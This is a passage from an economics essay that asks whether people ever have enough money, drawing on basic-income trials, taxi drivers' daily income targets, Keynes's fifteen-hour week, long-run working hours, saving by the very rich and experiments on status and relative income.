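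Other American trials have had better results for employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew found that grants raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results. *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income* (2026), an advocacy memo from the Economic Security Project, argues that cash strengthens employment and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes with relevant findings. But the memo also includes pilots that did not assign the money at random, and many people were returning to work after the pandemic anyway.

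Vivalt and colleagues' trial deserves more weight than most because it was large and paid more for longer. It also used employers' reports to state agencies. Those reports showed employment falling by 6.6 percentage points, whereas recipients' survey answers showed a fall of 2.3. Trials that rely on surveys may therefore miss part of the effect.

### Taxi drivers who stop at a target

Many taxi drivers choose their own hours, and their hourly earnings vary from day to day. Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997) studied the trip records of New York drivers and found that they tended to stop earlier on days when they earned more per hour. One explanation is that drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home when they reach it.

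The income effect cannot explain this, because one good day barely changes a driver's lifetime wealth. Standard theory therefore predicts that drivers will work longer when pay is high and take time off when it is low. Suppose one driver always stops at $300. Another has no target but finds each hour more tiring than the last, so the first hour must pay at least $3 to be worth driving and each later hour must pay $3 more than the one before, reaching $30 for the tenth.

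| Day | Pay per hour | Driver with a $300 target | Driver without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $25 | 12 hours, $300 | 8 hours, $200 |
| Ordinary | $30 | 10 hours, $300 | 10 hours, $300 |
| Good | $37.50 | 8 hours, $300 | 12 hours, $450 |

Both drive for 30 hours over the three days, but the driver without a target earns $950 and the other earns $900.

Errors in recorded hours can make drivers appear to have a daily earnings target. If a driver earns $300 in 10 hours but records only 8, researchers will calculate pay of $37.50 an hour instead of $30, and the driver will seem to have stopped early on a good day. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating each day's hourly pay from what other drivers earned.

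The economist Henry Farber doubted that targets mattered much. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he found that drivers may have a target on a given day, but that it varied a great deal from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. In 2015 he published an analysis of many more trip records, from five years of New York taxi driving, and found that drivers generally worked longer when pay was higher.

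Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng (2011) tried to reconcile the results by using a model in which drivers have targets for both income and hours, based on what they expect that day. Suppose a driver expects to earn $300 in 10 hours. On a good day, they reach $300 after 8 hours but may keep going until they have worked 10. On a bad day, they have only $250 after 10 hours and may keep going to earn the other $50. This would explain Farber's finding that hours were a better predictor than income of when drivers stopped. A target based on expectations can also change from day to day without being arbitrary.

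Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than earlier ones. An unexpected $50 in the last hour might lead a driver to stop, while the same $50 early in the shift would make little difference by the end. Thakral and Tô explain this with an earnings target that can adjust during the day, after a delay, when drivers earn more or less than they expected.

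Tiredness could produce some of this pattern without any target. Suppose some drivers are tired by mid-afternoon. On a bad day they go home then, leaving only energetic drivers, who will work late. On a good day, the tired drivers keep working until early evening because the pay is high. Someone who looked only at the early evening would see more drivers stopping on the good day and might conclude they had reached a target.

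Even a real target may not show how much money a person wants. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many treated the cash they needed that day as their target. They suggest that because the work is physically hard, drivers use the target as a personal rule to stop themselves from quitting early, which helps them earn more than they otherwise would. A driver who goes home satisfied with $300 will also usually return the next day to earn another $300.

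### Why working less does not mean having enough

Lottery winners who cut their hours may still want more money. Both winners and grant recipients spent more, whereas people who already had all they wanted to spend would have used the whole windfall to replace earnings. Golosov and colleagues estimate that American households raised their spending by about 58 cents for each dollar of windfall income. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that recipients in the Texas and Illinois trial spent 38 to 50 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods.

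Winners who keep working may care more about the work, their colleagues or their status than about the pay. Swedish winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, although they could have afforded a more enjoyable job at lower pay. Perhaps they already liked their jobs or found changing too much trouble.

Evidence from the Swedish couples also suggests that people do not simply compare their household's money with its needs. Married winners reduced their earnings by almost twice as much as their spouses did. If only the household's total wealth mattered, which spouse won should have made no difference. Winners may have felt more entitled to use the money for their own free time.

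A better test would be to change the pay of people who have already won. The person who values money logarithmically and stopped working once they had $360,000 a year would return if their hourly pay doubled, and would earn $36,000 a year in half their former hours. Someone who wanted only $36,000 a year would not return at any rate of pay. Winners who work mainly for companionship or status would probably stay in their jobs even after a large pay cut.

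## Working hours since 1800 and Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Economic growth has made most of the world richer over two centuries, mainly by raising what people produce in an hour. If people had wanted only a fixed amount of goods, they could have used that growth to work less and less. In 1930 Keynes predicted that they would soon work only fifteen hours a week.

### Keynes's prediction

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, if there were no important wars or increases in population. That requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

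Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever others have, but feel relative needs only if meeting those needs makes them superior to others. He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather put any further energy into something other than earning.

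Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as enough work to keep most people content, not as an estimate of how much work it would take to meet people's needs. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work at all, and suggested sharing out whatever remained. Three hours a day, he wrote, would be "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us".

Keynes accepted that some people would still "blindly pursue wealth", but he expected everyone else to stop admiring them. Once society no longer needed people to accumulate wealth, he thought, it would regard the love of money for its own sake as close to a mental illness. This change in attitudes is his only real reason for expecting relative needs to matter less, and it is weak. If everyone becomes eight times richer, nobody moves ahead of anybody else, so a person who wants to outdo the neighbours has as much reason to work as before.

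### How far hours have fallen

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) compiles records for 57 countries and regions. It counts paid jobs and unpaid work on family farms and in family businesses, but not housework. Workers averaged about 3,200 hours a year in 1800, or 60 to 65 hours every week, and about 2,100 in 2025. Europeans now average about 1,600, equivalent to 35 hours a week with five weeks' holiday. Most of the worldwide fall happened between 1860 and 1980.

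Output per hour grew about 24-fold over the whole period, and output per person about 15-fold. Andreescu and colleagues conclude that people took 35% to 40% of the rise in productivity as leisure, meaning that output per person is 35% to 40% lower than it would be if people still worked the hours of 1800. Hours responded only weakly to productivity. On average they fell by about 0.15% for each 1% rise in output per hour, so a doubling of productivity cut hours by about 10%. At that rate, getting from 2,100 hours a year to the 780 of a fifteen-hour week would take a further 740-fold rise in productivity.

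Starting the series in 1800 makes the fall in working hours look larger, because hours were unusually long then. In European manufacturing, they rose between the 1770s and the 1830s. Gilmore, in a history of working time for the OECD, notes that studies of hunter-gatherers repeatedly find them working far less than people in rich Western societies. This may be because foragers want little, but they also have few ways to store or carry what they could gain by working longer.

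Yearly working hours also leave out retirement. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, used the death and retirement rates of the time to estimate how a 20-year-old British man could expect to spend the rest of his life. The estimate includes home production, which means unpaid work such as cooking and childcare.

| For a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to live | 47.1 | 59.4 |
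| Years in retirement | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| Years before retirement | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Hours of paid work a year | 2,500 | 1,840 |
| Lifetime hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 |
| Lifetime hours of leisure and home production | 169,152 | 267,959 |

Leisure and home production together rose by 58%, and 69% of the gain came in retirement. Crafts calculates that Keynes would have predicted a rise of 53%, based on a fifteen-hour week and the population forecasts of the 1930s. Leisure alone rose less, by about 42%, because men now do more housework, though this figure depends on a guess about how little they did in 1931.

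Much of the gain came from living longer, which accounts for about three quarters of the extra years of retirement. The number of years before retirement hardly changed. Lifetime paid work fell by a quarter, entirely because men worked fewer hours a year. This fall is a better measure than the 58% of how much income people gave up for free time, although men could also have worked for pay during some of their extra years and mostly did not.

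Keynes was right about growth, as British output per person by 2011 was already about five times its 1931 level. If everyone had been content with the output of 1931, men could have worked about seven hours a week. People clearly wanted more than the living standards of 1931, though a higher level may be enough for them.

### A model of slowly falling hours

Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that working hours fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run. They argue that this could happen without any change in people's preferences. In their model, higher pay shortens hours through the income effect and lengthens them through the substitution effect, and the income effect is slightly stronger.

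When hourly pay doubles, an hour's work buys twice as much. People will therefore cut their hours only if the value of one more unit of spending falls by more than half. For someone who values money logarithmically and lives on their wages, a doubling of spending exactly halves that value, so their hours never change. To explain falling hours, Boppart and Krusell need a curve that bends more sharply than the logarithm. Hours then follow the rule

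*h* = *A* × *w*⁻ᵛ,

where *h* is hours, *w* is output per hour, *A* is a constant and *v* measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. They estimate *v* at about 0.2. If productivity grows by 2% a year, hours fall by about 0.4% and spending rises by about 1.6%.

If the burden of work grows with the square of the hours worked, one curve that fits gives spending of *c* a value of −2/√*c*. The table uses this curve for a person who starts at 47 hours a week, close to the 48 that British men averaged in 1931.

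| Hourly pay | Hours a week | Spending | Value of one more unit of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 41 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 31 | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 15 | 96 | 0.001 |

In this example, the value a person gets from spending rises towards a ceiling of zero but never reaches it. The person works less and less while always wanting more money, so the long fall in working hours does not show that people have a point of enough.

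In the model, a 47-hour week that shrinks by 0.4% a year is still about 31 hours after a century, far from the 15 Keynes predicted. To reach 15, it would have to shrink by about 1.1% a year, nearly three times as fast. British men's yearly hours actually fell by just under 0.4% a year between 1931 and 2011. Even if pay rose eightfold, *v* would have to be about 0.55 to produce a fifteen-hour week.

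In a rival model, people need a minimum amount of goods, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they have above it. They work long hours while the minimum is hard to earn, then fewer as it gets easier, but hours level off once the minimum takes up little of their income. Boppart and Krusell doubt that this could produce such a long and steady decline, though they leave the question open. The rival model would fit the United States, where hours per person of working age have been roughly flat since 1950. Boppart and Krusell reply that American hours per worker kept falling, and that hours per person held steady only because many more people, especially women, took jobs. But Andreescu and colleagues find that hours everywhere have responded less to productivity since 1980, which is easier to explain with the rival model.

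### Why hours did not fall further

Economists have offered several explanations for why working hours have not fallen to the fifteen a week that Keynes forecast. Only two of those in the table imply that wants are insatiable in any sense.

| Explanation | Does it imply insatiable wants? |
|---|---|
| New goods | Yes, for goods in general, if new ones keep arriving; each single want may still have a limit |
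| Relative consumption | Yes, for position, because the target rises with what others have |
| Inequality | No; many workers received little of the growth |
| Bargaining power and law | No; people would work less if they could |
| Enjoyable work | No; people want the work, not the extra pay |
| Saving for old age | No; people need a larger sum, but a finite one |

Keynes wrote as if absolute needs were a fixed list, although people now want goods that did not exist in 1930, such as smartphones. New goods probably explain much of why the living standards of 1931 no longer seem enough. But they can also make free time more attractive. Crafts cites Dora Costa's finding that cheaper and more varied recreation made retirement more enjoyable. Some historians think that new consumer goods led households to work longer in the eighteenth century. Andreescu and colleagues doubt this, because wages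 were very low and the average height of Britons fell markedly between the 1770s and the 1830s, which looks more like a sign of hardship than of a taste for luxuries.

In *Work time reduction*, Spencer (2026) argues that Keynes underestimated relative needs. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and would happily work 30 if others did too. Anyone who cuts their hours alone falls 25% behind in income, so nobody does. Experiments confirm that many people care about their relative position. But people also compared themselves with others between 1860 and 1980, when hours fell fastest. If relative consumption explains the slowdown since then, either this rivalry has grown stronger or people have found it harder to agree on shorter hours.

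Andreescu and colleagues favour bargaining power as the explanation. Most employees cannot freely choose their hours, and the large fall in working hours coincided with the rise of trade unions and workers' parties. Hours fell more in Europe, where these organisations were stronger, than in the United States, and the fall slowed as unions weakened. Output per hour in Germany and France is now about the same as in the United States, yet Americans work longer. Some economists attribute the difference to higher European taxes, but European hours began to fall well before modern tax systems existed.

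Boppart and Krusell reply that, over a century or more, institutions respond to what people want. The self-employed are a useful check because no employer sets their hours, and their hours have moved in the same direction as those of employees. Andreescu and colleagues take this as evidence that social norms and policy influence hours, but it fits Boppart and Krusell's account at least as well. The two explanations are compatible, since growth may make people want shorter hours while bargaining determines how soon they get them.

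Inequality matters because Keynes reasoned from averages. Boppart and Krusell point out that median American wages have barely grown in recent decades, so the typical worker has had little extra income to exchange for leisure. Spencer adds that the rising cost of housing and other necessities, including health insurance in the United States, keeps people working. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because well-paid people have not been the first to cut their hours. Crafts reports that between 1974 and 2014 the paid work of highly educated British men rose from 320 to 332 minutes a day, averaged over the whole week, while that of the least educated fell from 356 to 318.

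Educated men may work longer because their jobs have become more interesting. If so, Keynes's main mistake was to underestimate how much work would satisfy "the old Adam". But they may equally be competing for promotion or saving for longer retirements, and the time diaries don't show which of these motives matter.

Crafts emphasises saving for old age. A man who reached 65 could expect another 11.4 years of life in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times as much money to maintain the same standard of living. If his pension depended on his final salary, going half-time at 55 would have cost him about 8.8 years' salary in lost pay and pension at 1931 life expectancy, and 11 at 2011 life expectancy.

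This reason is sound but doesn't explain most of the gap. Ignoring interest and state pensions, a man in 1931 had to pay for 47.1 years of life with what he earned in the 42.4 years before retirement, and a man in 2011 had to pay for 59.4 years with earnings from 43.0. To spend the same amount each year, the second man would have to earn about 24% more per working year. That would lengthen a fifteen-hour week to about 19 hours, not 35.

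### Hours worked since the spread of AI

Artificial intelligence gives workers a new opportunity to take productivity gains as free time. Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* cites a European Central Bank survey in which 52% of workers used AI at work in 2026, double the share in 2024. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time.

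So far there is little sign that people who save time with AI go home earlier. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that AI cut the time Korean workers needed for their work by 3.8%, but that the workers mainly spent the saved time on leisure at work. According to Tech.co, a study of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 found time savings of 2.8% and no significant effect on hours or earnings.

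Some evidence links AI to longer hours. Using American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and the Extended Workday* that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Counts describes an eight-month study of a 200-employee technology company, where people who used AI took on more tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

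These studies cover too short a time to show whether AI will eventually shorten the working week. If hours respond to AI as they have responded to other productivity gains since 1800, a worker who saves three hours a week will eventually work only about half an hour less.

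## Why the very rich keep accumulating

Someone with $10 billion does not need to work long hours to pay the rent or save for a longer retirement, as many people do. At a 5% return, that fortune yields $500 million a year, so its owner would have to spend about $1.4 million a day to stop getting richer.

Associated Press' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) reports an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that just over 3,300 billionaires own $19.7 trillion, an average of about $6 billion each. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports that Elon Musk led the Forbes ranking on 1 December with $890 billion, followed by Jeff Bezos with $377 billion. At a 5% annual return, Musk's fortune would yield about $122 million a day. The tenth-richest person has $150 billion, so even the $100 billion top prize in Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery would not put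 a winner in the top ten.

A growing fortune does not prove that its owner wants more. Shares can rise in price while their owner does nothing, so even someone who had lost all interest in money could get richer. Steve Ballmer stopped running Microsoft in 2014 and is still eighth on the list, with $153 billion. Rising share prices do not explain why so many rich people neither spend their money nor give it away, or why some go on working for more.

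### Carroll's model of saving

Economists usually explain saving with the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work and spend the money in old age. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared this model with surveys of American households from 1983 to 1995. Under the model, even the rich should be running down their wealth quickly by about age 80. In the surveys, the wealth of the richest 1% grew more slowly or stopped growing at around 65, but did not noticeably fall. Even when Carroll assumed that people care as much about the future as the present, the model predicted far less wealth than the richest 1% owned.

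A retired person who wants to spend everything but does not know when they will die can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life in exchange for a lump sum. Households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in this form on average, counting state pensions and the value of their homes, while the richest 1% held only 10%. This suggests that the very rich do not aim to spend everything, but Carroll does not treat it as proof, because annuities may be poor value and cannot cover a sudden large medical bill.

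He proposed that people value wealth itself as well as what they buy with it. In his simplest case, a person with total wealth *w* spends *c* and keeps the rest, *s* = *w* − *c*. The value of the result is

*V* = −1/*c* + ln(*s* + 1).

A little more spending adds value at the rate 1/*c*², and a little more kept wealth adds it at the rate 1/(*s* + 1). The person does best by spending until these rates are equal.

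| Total wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept | Value per extra unit, spent or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% | 0.01 |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% | 0.0001 |

Anyone with less than 1 unit spends it all. Above 1 unit, the share kept rises towards 100% as wealth grows, because the value of spending another unit falls faster than the value of keeping one. Doubling spending cuts the value of another unit spent to a quarter, while doubling *s* + 1, where *s* is the amount kept, cuts the value of another unit kept only to a half.

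The person with 10,099 units keeps nearly all of them but hardly cares about having one more. Carroll points out that the model requires only a weak desire for wealth, as long as the desire to spend is weaker still, so the rich need not be obsessively greedy. He adds that many luxuries, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets, so a billionaire who buys them still owns the wealth.

Carroll's formula has no point of enough, because the logarithm never stops rising. But his data are also consistent with a point of enough. If the value of wealth peaked at $10 trillion, nobody alive would have reached the peak. And if people wanted to spend only a certain amount and did not care about the rest of their money, the rest would still pile up. Carroll also argues that a love of the job, of status, of power or of philanthropy would lead to much the same saving as a love of wealth. His model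 is good evidence that the richest people do not save only to spend later, but it cannot show what they save for.

### Other reasons to hold on to a fortune

The table lists six other motives and, for each, one way a person with that motive would differ from someone who wanted wealth for its own sake.

| Motive | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Leaving money to heirs | Give it to them early if that saves tax |
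| Precaution | Stop adding to the fortune once it covers any plausible loss |
| Control of a company | Part readily with shares that carry no votes |
| Giving to good causes | Give during their lifetime when delay has no benefit |
| Standing among peers | Accept a loss that shrinks every rival's fortune in the same proportion |
| Enjoyment of the work | Keep working even if someone else receives the profits |

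Few rich people say that they save for their heirs. In a 1992 survey that Carroll used, 2% of the richest 1% called it their main reason and 4% put it among their top five. Yet UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025* (2025) estimates that billionaires will pass on about $6.9 trillion by 2040, at least $5.9 trillion of it to their children. These inheritances do not show why the owners kept the money, since whatever they still have when they die must go to someone.

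*Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021) gives bequests more weight. It models saving using records of ordinary American retirees from 1996 to 2014. Removing the wish to leave bequests lowers total wealth in the model by 14.8%, removing medical costs lowers it by 3.1%, and removing both lowers it by 42.5%. The combined effect is so large because the same savings can serve both purposes, so people still have a reason to save when only one is removed. Richer households saved more for bequests than for medical costs. But retirees with children did not run down their wealth at a noticeably different rate from those without. The estimated strength of the bequest motive also depends partly on how much people keep, so a retiree who simply liked being rich could look like one who was saving for heirs.

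Deathbed planning offers a better test. *Bequest and Tax Planning* (Kopczuk, 2007) examined wealthy Americans' estate tax returns and found that a final illness lasting months or years reduced the reported value of the estate by 15% to 20%. Medical bills and lost income could not explain the drop. Kopczuk concludes that people rearranged their affairs once they knew they were dying. They cared who got the money, but cared more about keeping it while they lived. Some may have delayed because they disliked thinking about death or wanted security or control, so the result is not clear evidence of a love of wealth itself. The economist Suari-Andreu found a similar drop after long illnesses in Dutch data, mainly among the richest married men, and reads it as evidence of a bequest motive.

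Precaution is a poor explanation for why people accumulate billions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in a month when the company's stock fell by 25%, and still had $133 billion. Precaution should also lead people to save a smaller share of their income as they get richer, because a larger fortune already covers more of the possible losses.

Control is a more plausible motive for founders, whose shares often carry the votes that let them run the company. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away his surplus money would mean giving away control. Some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg, own shares with extra votes and can sell many of their other shares without losing control. If founders keep their shares to keep control, those with extra votes should be more willing than others to sell or give shares away.

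Some rich people say they accumulate wealth to give it away. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy* compares what rich Americans who died in 2007 left to charity with what they had given over their last five years. Most left nothing to charity. The rest left many times more than they had recently been giving, although giving earlier would almost always have reduced their tax. This looks more like reluctance to part with money than saving for a gift. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, shows that pleasure in holding wealth could explain such delays, and that people who feel it may give more in the long run because they save more.

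Others want money for expensive projects. In the latest UBS survey, nearly three quarters of billionaires said they wanted to invest in "moonshots", or uncertain but potentially transformative ventures in areas such as AI, robotics and energy. Such projects can use almost any amount of money, so a person could want money without limit while caring about it only as a means. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that the end limits the means.

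The oil billionaire H. L. Hunt said that money was "just a way of keeping score", which could reflect a wish for status, enjoyment of the work, or both. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues) found that rich people in the Netherlands spent as much time working as everyone else. Enjoyment of work could explain why they go on earning, but it doesn't explain why they keep the money.

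### How much more millionaires say they need

*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) draws on a survey of 2,026 people in 17 countries, each worth at least $1 million. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who gave less than 10 then chose how much their wealth would have to increase to raise their happiness by one point. The most common answer, given by 37%, was that no increase would be enough. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth.

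The survey then asked some of them what it would take to reach a perfect 10.

| Wealth needed for a perfect 10 | Share of the 887 people asked |
|---|---|
| No increase would do it | 13% |
| 10% more | 3% |
| 50% more | 10% |
| Double | 23% |
| Five times as much | 24% |
| Ten times as much | 27% |

About half of those asked wanted at least five times what they had. But those asked did not include anyone who rated their happiness at 9 or 10, or anyone who had said that no increase would raise it by a point. Those who wanted five or ten times as much made up only about 22% of all 2,026 millionaires in the survey.

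The answers did not differ reliably with wealth. People with $10 million and people with $1 million named similar multiples of their wealth, so the richer group needed about ten times as many extra dollars. This fits a target that rises in proportion to wealth and so always stays out of reach. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow the same people as they grew richer, and only 76 respondents had $10 million or more. A "perfect 10" is also an extreme standard, and many people may be content without it.

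The millionaires' forecasts also look far too optimistic. People with at least $10 million were on average only about a fifth of a point happier than those with less than $2 million, but everyone who answered the second question was at least two points short of 10.

### Working for more than one can use

Perhaps people keep earning because they never consider whether they have enough. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested this with chocolate. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could earn each chocolate by repeatedly pressing a button that interrupted the music with a harsh sawing noise. They could eat the chocolates afterwards but not take any home, so they had no reason to earn more than they would eat.

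In one experiment, people earned chocolates by pressing a key to hear noise. High earners needed 20 presses for each chocolate and low earners needed 120. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. According to HuffPost, high earners had expected to eat 3.75, so they had not simply misjudged their appetites. Both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time, so people seem to have worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough chocolate.

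In a second experiment, participants earned jokes and then had to read all of them within three minutes. The best number to earn was about 6.6, because more jokes would go by too quickly to enjoy. Participants earned 11.3 on average. The researchers asked another group to think first about how many jokes they wanted, and that group earned 6.9 on average and was happier at the end.

These people worked past the point at which they had enough. Their extra work therefore reflected inattention rather than a limitless desire for chocolate or jokes, so long hours alone are poor evidence of an insatiable motive. Hsee does not claim that the results carry over directly to real life. Money can be saved, whereas the chocolates had to stay in the laboratory, and a billionaire has had years to think about how much is enough, so inattention may explain a few extra years of work better than it explains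 a lifetime of building companies.

### The people who stopped

Billionaires are also a biased sample, because people who decided that $5 million was enough usually stopped before they became billionaires. Suppose 1,000 entrepreneurs each have $1 million. One hundred of them never feel they have enough, and the other 900 have a 30% chance of stopping each time their wealth doubles. It takes about ten doublings to reach $1 billion. If no business fails, all of the first 100 become billionaires, but only about 25 of the others do. People who never feel they have enough then make up 80% of the billionaires, although they were only 10% of the entrepreneurs.

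The same bias could explain why richer people report a stronger desire for wealth, a pattern the psychologist Zhechen Wang describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. It also affects historical anecdotes. Carroll quotes a historian's account of Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. Their targets seem to have moved, but a man who kept such a promise would be less likely to appear in a history of the very rich.

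Carnegie eventually stopped accumulating wealth. He sold his steel company in 1901 and gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died. A fair study of people like him would start with every founder who received an offer of, say, $50 million for their company, and follow both those who sold and left and those who refused. A founder who sold and then started another company might still be working for enjoyment or status, so researchers would also need to look at what founders did with the money.

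Heirs are a useful comparison because they can become rich without choosing to pursue wealth. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies in which people who received large inheritances became less likely to work. Like the lottery winners, many heirs seem to want free time more than a larger fortune.

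## Experiments on relative position and status

Someone who wants to be richer than their rivals cannot name a fixed sum that would be enough, because the amount they need depends on what their rivals have. The same is true of anyone who wants more respect than others get. Researchers have tried to measure how common such wishes are, and whether people who gain status want it less.

### Positional goods

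The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that economic growth cannot provide for everyone, such as top jobs and houses in secluded places. Each new house built in a secluded place makes it less secluded. In 1985 the economist Robert Frank used the term more broadly, for goods whose value depends strongly on how they compare with what other people have. A suit is partly positional in this sense. It keeps its wearer warm whatever others wear, but it impresses an interviewer only if it looks better than the other candidates' suits.

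In an office of ten, only one person can have the highest salary, however much everyone earns, so if two or more people want it, at least one will be disappointed. Not every wish about relative pay causes this conflict. Nine of the ten can avoid having the lowest salary, and all ten could be content if each wanted only to earn the same as the others.

Their efforts can also leave all of them worse off. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Ben, have equally good suits. Having the better suit is worth $3,000 to either of them, having the worse one costs them $3,000, and a new suit costs $1,000. The table shows each person's net gain or loss.

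| | Ben keeps his old suit | Ben buys a new suit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps her old suit | Ann $0, Ben $0 | Ann −$3,000, Ben +$2,000 |
| Ann buys a new suit | Ann +$2,000, Ben −$3,000 | Ann −$1,000, Ben −$1,000 |

Ann does better by buying, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore buy, and each ends up $1,000 poorer with the same rank as before. They then face the same choice about an even better suit, and will stop only when the next improvement costs more than $3,000.

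Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such competition imposes large economic costs on other people as well as hurting their feelings. He proposes a tax modelled on pollution charges. In the example, a tax of $2,500 on each new suit would raise its price to $3,500, so neither Ann nor Ben would buy one.

### Choosing between rank and amount

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income and higher rank.

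People cared more about rank for some goods than for others. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such results, Solnick and Hemenway found that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. Their 2005 study found that health and safety were also among the least positional. Being better looking than a rival may help someone win a partner, while a week's holiday is restful whatever holidays other people take.

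A larger survey found less interest in rank. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between a monthly income of €3,000 while others received €2,000 and one of €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the €3,000 income. The Germans could also answer that they had no preference, which the American survey did not allow, so the two results are not directly comparable. For leisure time, 25.3% chose the higher rank and 50.5% the larger amount. Their child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than amount.

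People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt, which suggests that the questions measure rivalry. There was also some sign that people satisfied with their income were more likely to choose a higher relative income. If so, rank matters more once people have enough to live on, and Keynes's relative needs would become more important as a country gets richer.

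*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects this survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Many migrants, for example, leave a poor country where they ranked fairly high for a rich one where they rank low. But migrants may still compare themselves with people at home, so their choice does not prove they are indifferent to rank.

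### Measuring how much rank matters

A single choice between two worlds shows that someone cares about rank, but not how much. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, estimated the strength of this concern for different goods. One formula that fits their measure is

*v* = ln *x* − *γ* ln *y*,

where *v* is the value to the person, *x* is their own level, *y* is other people's average level and *γ* is the degree of positionality. If *γ* is 0, only the person's own level matters. If *γ* is 1, only the ratio between their level and other people's matters. At 0.5, the two count equally.

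Suppose a person finds two worlds equally good. Setting their values equal gives

*γ* = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁) ÷ ln(*y*₂/*y*₁),

where the small numbers refer to the first and second worlds. The measure is thus the proportional change in the person's own level, in logarithms, divided by the proportional change in everyone else's.

In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) applied this measure to status. They asked 715 online workers to imagine that status could be scored from 1 to 7 and to compare two worlds. In the first, the person's own status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In the second, everyone else's averaged 4, and the person's own status varied between versions of the question. If it was 4.5, the formula gives ln(4.5/5) ÷ ln(4/6), or 0.26, so anyone who preferred the second world had a positionality of at least 0.26.

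Each person saw only one version.

| Own status when others average 4 | Positionality of someone who finds the worlds equally good | Share who preferred this to 5 among 6s |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

The average positionality was 0.52, but people differed widely. In the first row, a quarter chose to have others above them, although their own status would have been 5 either way. In the last row, 27% chose to lose a third of their status even though they would still be below average. Some may have wanted to narrow the gap between themselves and other people from 1 point to 0.67, and some may have answered carelessly.

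Positionality shows how much less people gain when everyone advances together. With a positionality of 0.52, a person whose level doubles along with everyone else's gains only 48% as much as if theirs alone had doubled. Positionality does not show whether people can have enough. A person who cares only about relative status might be content with twice the average, or might always want a larger lead. The formula can't show such a limit because it uses a logarithm, which never stops rising.

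### Status in groups of five

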